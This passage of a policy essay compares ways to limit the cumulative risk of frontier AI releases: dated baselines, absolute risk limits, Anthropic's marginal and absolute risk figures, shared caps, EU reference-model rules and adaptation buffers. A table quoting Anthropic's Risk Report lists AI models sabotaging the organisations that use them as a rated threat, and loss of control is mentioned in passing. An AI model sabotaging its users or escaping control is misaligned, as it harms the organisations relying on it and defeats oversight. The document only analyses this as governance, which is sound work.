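Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also uses a baseline that excludes AI's contribution. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to become twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Gradual automation therefore can't raise the baseline. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 version of the policy instead used the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic can change even a dated baseline by rewriting its policy.

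The usual objection is that a baseline fixed at a past date can block a model that would change almost nothing. In the earlier example, there were 10 successful attacks a year with the models of 2023, there are 19 with the models already public, and there would be 20 after a new release. A developer that tolerates an increase of two over 2023 has to withhold its model. Withholding it prevents one attack a year, but the other nine added since 2023 still happen. If competitors ignore the baseline, the developer also loses customers to them.

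Anthropic makes a similar argument to explain why it no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies do. Its competitor clause had already made that promise conditional. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. Williams and Freund largely accept the argument but point out that Anthropic gave something up, because a pause would have been a credible sign that it took the danger seriously and might have prompted others to act.

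Anthropic will follow the stricter recommendations it makes for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. This removes the competitive disadvantage of following them, but if every company makes the same conditional promise and waits for proof that the others have started, none of them has to start.

The objection applies to using a dated baseline to block a release. A developer could instead compare its model with the 2023 baseline, publish the result and base the release decision on other grounds. Readers would then learn that yearly attacks had doubled since 2023, which a comparison of 20 attacks with 19 would not show.

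A baseline fixed at a past date still has two weaknesses, even if every developer cooperates. The comparison becomes harder to carry out each year, because evaluators have to find people willing to work without modern AI, keep AI-written answers out of their search results, and rely on the models of 2023 still being available. The baseline also limits how dangerous each model may be but not how many models there are. Twenty models could each stay just below the threshold and together still pose a large risk of accidents or loss of control.

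### A limit on absolute risk

In many industries, a regulator decides how much risk is acceptable before anyone estimates it. The operator then works out how likely and how severe an accident would be. If the result exceeds the limit, the operator adds safeguards and repeats the estimate. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a plant's risk to a member of the public is unacceptable if the yearly chance of death is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million.

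*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using such limits more cautiously for AI, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. A company would start with a limit on the chance of, say, a biological attack that kills thousands. It would then map the steps an attacker has to take, work out how capable a model would have to be to push the risk past the limit, and use that level as a capability threshold. Its everyday decisions would rely mainly on capability tests. The paper argues that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the underlying limit, and that setting it in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it estimated is acceptable.

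The proposed limit is not absolute for every harm. For harms that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, the paper says a threshold should usually cover the increase AI causes and not the total. Such a threshold still needs a baseline, and it controls the total only if regulators keep that baseline fixed. If the baseline moves, the total can drift upwards as before.

Regulators also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the paper reports limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

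Estimating the risk at all is harder. Ziosi and colleagues explain that AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which show that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. Test results are poor predictors of real-world behaviour, and for some dangers, such as loss of control, there is no historical record to check an estimate against. Companies also tend to judge each type of risk separately and seldom explain how they combine the results. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

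Numbers can make such estimates look more precise than they are, but estimates expressed in words can't be added together. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with EU law, accepts risk estimates such as "moderate" or "critical". If five companies each reported a moderate risk, nobody could calculate from those labels whether the total exceeded a limit.

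According to Anthropic, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge by February 2026, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. A limit on absolute risk would not settle a case like this unless it also specified who must prove that the risk is above or below the limit.

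A safety margin is one way to specify this. If the true risk could be twice the estimate, a limit of 1% allows only models with an estimated risk of 0.5% or less. The EU's Code requires a margin that accounts for weak testing, later improvements in a model's capabilities, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave the margin out.

A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader division of labour in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before certifying a model. This would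 stop companies from judging themselves, but governments would still have to decide who appoints the auditors and which international bodies set the standards.

### Two figures instead of one

A developer can keep the marginal comparison and publish a second figure beside it. Anthropic began doing this in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines two assessments for each type of catastrophe it covers:

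- The marginal risk is the risk from Anthropic's systems "over and above the risks posed by other AI developers' systems".
- The absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours".

The second definition is unusual because it describes an imaginary industry in which every developer is as careful as Anthropic. Suppose there are five developers, their risks add up, and Anthropic's models cause a 0.2% yearly risk of some catastrophe. Anthropic would report a marginal risk of 0.2% and an absolute risk of 1%, which is the total if the other four were equally careful. But if each of the other four actually causes a risk of 1%, the real total is 4.2%, which neither figure shows.

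The second figure is still useful because it tests whether Anthropic's own practices would be safe enough if everyone followed them. The company can't lower it by pointing to a reckless competitor. It would also rise if Anthropic's models became more dangerous as fast as everyone else's, while the marginal figure might not change.

The February report's summary gives one overall rating for each threat:

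| Threat | Anthropic's overall rating |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research in key fields | Very low |
| People use AI to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| People use AI to make new types of chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded from these ratings that developing and releasing its models had so far passed a cost-benefit test for society. But ratings in words make gradual change hard to see. A risk could grow from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000, and Anthropic might reasonably call it "very low" both times. To show a trend, the reports would need numbers, or at least a fixed definition of each phrase.

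Unlike an assessment of a single release, each report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally, so splitting an upgrade into ten small releases doesn't reduce the reported risk. Anthropic plans to publish a report every three to six months, which is slow for an industry in which competitors can release several leading models in a single summer.

Version 3.0 of the policy also added a check on marginal-risk reasoning. According to Williams and Freund, if a decision to continue rests partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group that helps oversee the company. This means people other than the staff who want to release the model have to accept the argument. But neither body is required to withhold approval, and Anthropic can publish a report that calls the risk unacceptably high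 and still release the model. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause as much alarm as a pause.

They also criticise the company for "grading its own homework". Version 3.0 required an independent review only if a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had removed a significant amount from the public report. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says the trust did not request one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time. He welcomes the August report's coverage of both kinds of risk.

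### A cap on the cumulative increase

A cap limits the increase from all releases together. Officials record the risk at the start, set the largest total increase they will allow, and check each new release against the room that remains. Suppose the yearly risk of some attack starts at 1%, each release adds 0.5 percentage points, and all developers share a cap of 2 points above the start:

| Release | Risk before | Risk if released | Increase since the start | Decision |
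|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | Allowed |
| 2nd | 1.5% | 2% | 1 point | Allowed |
| 3rd | 2% | 2.5% | 1.5 points | Allowed |
| 4th | 2.5% | 3% | 2 points | Allowed |
| 5th | 3% | 3.5% | 2.5 points | Refused |

The fifth release adds no more risk than the first, so if the only limit were on each release, 20 such models could all pass and would raise the total risk to 11%. The cap would still allow a true duplicate, which adds no risk and so uses none of the remaining room. The cap therefore avoids the main objection to a dated baseline.

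The Clean Air Act's increments work this way for pollution, but no regulator applies a shared cap to AI. Officials would have to measure the total risk to enforce one, and no developer has enough information to do that for them. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Whoever measures the total would need access to both kinds of information.

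It would also need much better estimates than anyone has now. Suppose the cap is 3% and officials put the current risk at 2.5%, but the true figure could be half or twice that. They could not tell whether the industry had used less than half of the cap, at 1.25%, or passed it long ago, at 5%.

Allocating the room is a political problem as much as a technical one. If it goes to whoever applies first, developers will rush. If five developers receive equal shares, each gets 0.4 points, which is less than a single release needs. They would have to improve their safeguards or buy room from one another, and both could be good results. An auction would favour the richest companies, whose models may not be the most useful. Officials could instead give the room to the models that benefit society most, but they would need to compare, for example, a medical research tool with a programming assistant.

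Open-weight models would also have to count differently, because they would keep their share of the pool permanently unless better defences reduced the risk. A company that withdraws a closed model could return its share, because nobody can use the model any more.

A shared cap is hard to imagine without a regulator that covers every leading developer. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all of them, deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules. These measures would provide some of the institutions a cap needs, but Anthropic proposes judging each developer's case for safety, not setting a shared risk budget.

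### Rules about the earlier model

A moving baseline is less dangerous if developers can't choose just any earlier model for comparison. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, limits this choice. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code requires outside assessors under certain conditions. A developer doesn't need them if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

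Under the Code, the reference model must either have passed the full risk assessment, with a finding that its risk is acceptable, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to make the comparison, and have no other reason to think its risk is unacceptable. The new model must not create any materially different way of causing harm. It must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests, and have no known differences that would likely increase the risk.

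The American rule for medical devices let companies cite products that doctors had abandoned because they worked badly. The EU's rule is stricter because it requires the reference model's own risk to be acceptable. It also discourages comparisons with the least careful competitor, because a developer seldom knows enough about another company's closed model. But models that were already on the market can qualify without having passed the full assessment, an exception that resembles the American treatment of devices sold before 1976.

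Risk could also build up through a long chain of comparisons. If a developer could compare each new model with the last one approved, and each scored one point higher on risk, a difference small enough to count as negligible, the tenth would score ten points above the original. Regulators could prevent this by requiring every reference model to have gone through the full set of tests itself.

The Code has a different rule for theft. A developer is exempt from the Code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. The open model can serve as the comparator even if it isn't safe. This is reasonable for theft, since a thief could download the open model anyway. Unlike Google DeepMind's provision, the exemption can't be based on a closed model.

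Even so, the security exemption has a moving baseline, because the duty to protect a closed model disappears whenever someone publishes a stronger open one. Developers also have to decide what "less capable" means. A closed model might do worse than an open one overall but better in biology, which would give a thief interested in biology a good reason to steal it.

A policy can also use the most careful competitor as the point of comparison. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match another company's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can adopt them at a similar cost. A rule like this tends to raise standards, provided companies reveal enough about their safeguards for others to recognise the better ones.

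Like the European railway rule, these rules compare models one at a time and do not limit how many can be released, so the combined risk can still grow.

### Scrutiny that depends on the frontier

Regulators could also accept that baselines move and concentrate on the releases most likely to raise them. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.ai propose this in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The amount of scrutiny depends on how an open model compares with the best closed ones:

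| Open model's capability | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above the best closed models | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| About equal to the best closed models | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below the best closed models | Simplified tests and self-governance by the community and industry |

This saves effort, since most open models are far behind the frontier. A small university team could not afford the tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

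However, the best closed models keep improving, so this baseline moves too. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability in January and 80 in December. An open model that scores 60 would need the standard tests in January but perhaps only the simplified ones in December, even though its abilities would be the same. Simplifying the tests is sensible only if defences have improved in the meantime.

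The leading open models could also stay in the lowest tier permanently. AISI estimated that two of them were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. The framework doesn't define "well below" in months or points. If that gap counts as "well below", the strongest open models could receive the lightest scrutiny every year while becoming steadily more dangerous.

The best closed model may also be the wrong comparison for misuse. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release, so most attackers could not use it. An open model might be much less capable than Mythos and still be the most powerful hacking tool available to criminals. Its marginal risk would be high, but a comparison with Mythos would suggest that it needs little scrutiny.

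The framework has other rules that don't depend on the frontier. It adopts "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, such as specified levels of danger from hacking or biological weapons, and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Developers should not release a model that crosses a red line until they have reassessed it, and a model that crosses only a yellow line should get only a restricted or gradual release. The thresholds are lower for open models than for closed ones, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. The framework also recommends testing what a skilled attacker could make a model do after retraining it.

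If developers respect the red lines, a model's distance from the frontier affects only how thoroughly they test it, and whether they may release it depends on whether it has crossed a line. But a simplified test could miss a model that has crossed one. Developers could make this less likely by choosing tests based on the model's capability in each field, measured on a fixed scale.

The framework acknowledges that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases. It calls for developers to review periodically whether the trend in capabilities warrants a different release threshold, but it does not specify whether the new threshold should be stricter or looser. A developer could tighten its threshold after concluding that total risk has become too high, or relax it after concluding that dangerous capabilities are now common enough to justify doing so. Z.ai has a commercial interest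 in the answer because its models are among those the framework covers.

### Defences before capabilities spread

A release does less damage if the people it could harm have had time to prepare. At first, only a few well-funded developers can build a model with a given dangerous capability. Costs then fall and others catch up, until almost anyone can obtain the capability. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use it to strengthen their defences.

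For each new capability, someone has to notice it in frontier models, estimate how soon it will spread, and help defenders prepare. Anthropic's Project Glasswing does some of this for hacking by giving selected organisations early access to Mythos. Anthropic has announced that it is extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying ways to make them and send policymakers recommendations for early detection and response.

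A developer could compare its release with the current state of society's defences. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* builds this comparison into its thresholds, so the same model may be too dangerous for a society with weak defences but acceptable once they improve. Its examples of better defences include mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and AI systems that detect cyberattacks. It notes that open models can also strengthen defences, because defenders can run and adapt them without depending on a supplier.

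An open model becomes available in every country at once. American hospitals may have fixed a flaw that thousands of hospitals elsewhere still have, so a developer that publishes weights would have to consider the least prepared countries as well as its own.

The buffer may also be too short. Suppose a new model could exploit a flaw in 10,000 computer systems, and defenders can repair 1,500 of them a month. Defenders will finish in time if open models take seven months to match the capability, but if open models take only four months, 4,000 systems will still be vulnerable. Vaccines and other biological defences can take years. A buffer also ends early if someone steals the weights or a developer publishes a leading model immediately.

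Better defences can also give developers a new excuse for adding risk. Suppose a programme to screen DNA orders reduces the risk of an attack by 0.5 percentage points. Five developers each release a model that adds 0.5 points, and each claims that the programme cancels out the increase. Together, the releases add 2.5 points and the programme removes only 0.5, so the risk rises by 2 points. Someone still has to track the total and make sure that each improvement offsets only one increase.

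### Which options limit the total?

The options can be combined. A regulator could, for example, use a cap together with a dated baseline and strict rules about reference models.

| Option | Does it limit total risk? | Does it disclose total risk? | Could it work without agreement among developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated baseline | In part, because it limits how dangerous each model may be but not how many there are | In part, by showing the change since a fixed date | Yes, though one developer acting alone may achieve little |
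| Limit on absolute risk | Only if it covers all models together | Yes, if the estimates cover all models and are public | Only as a limit on a developer's own models |
| Two published figures | No | In part, because Anthropic's second figure describes an imaginary industry | Yes |
| Cap on the cumulative increase | Yes, if someone can measure and enforce it | Yes | No, it needs a regulator or a binding agreement |
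| Rules about the earlier model | No, but they make it harder to justify a release by citing an unsafe model | No | Yes |
| Scrutiny based on the frontier | No, unless developers also respect fixed red lines | No | Yes |
| Defences before capabilities spread | No, but they can reduce it | No | Yes, though a competitor can shorten the time available |
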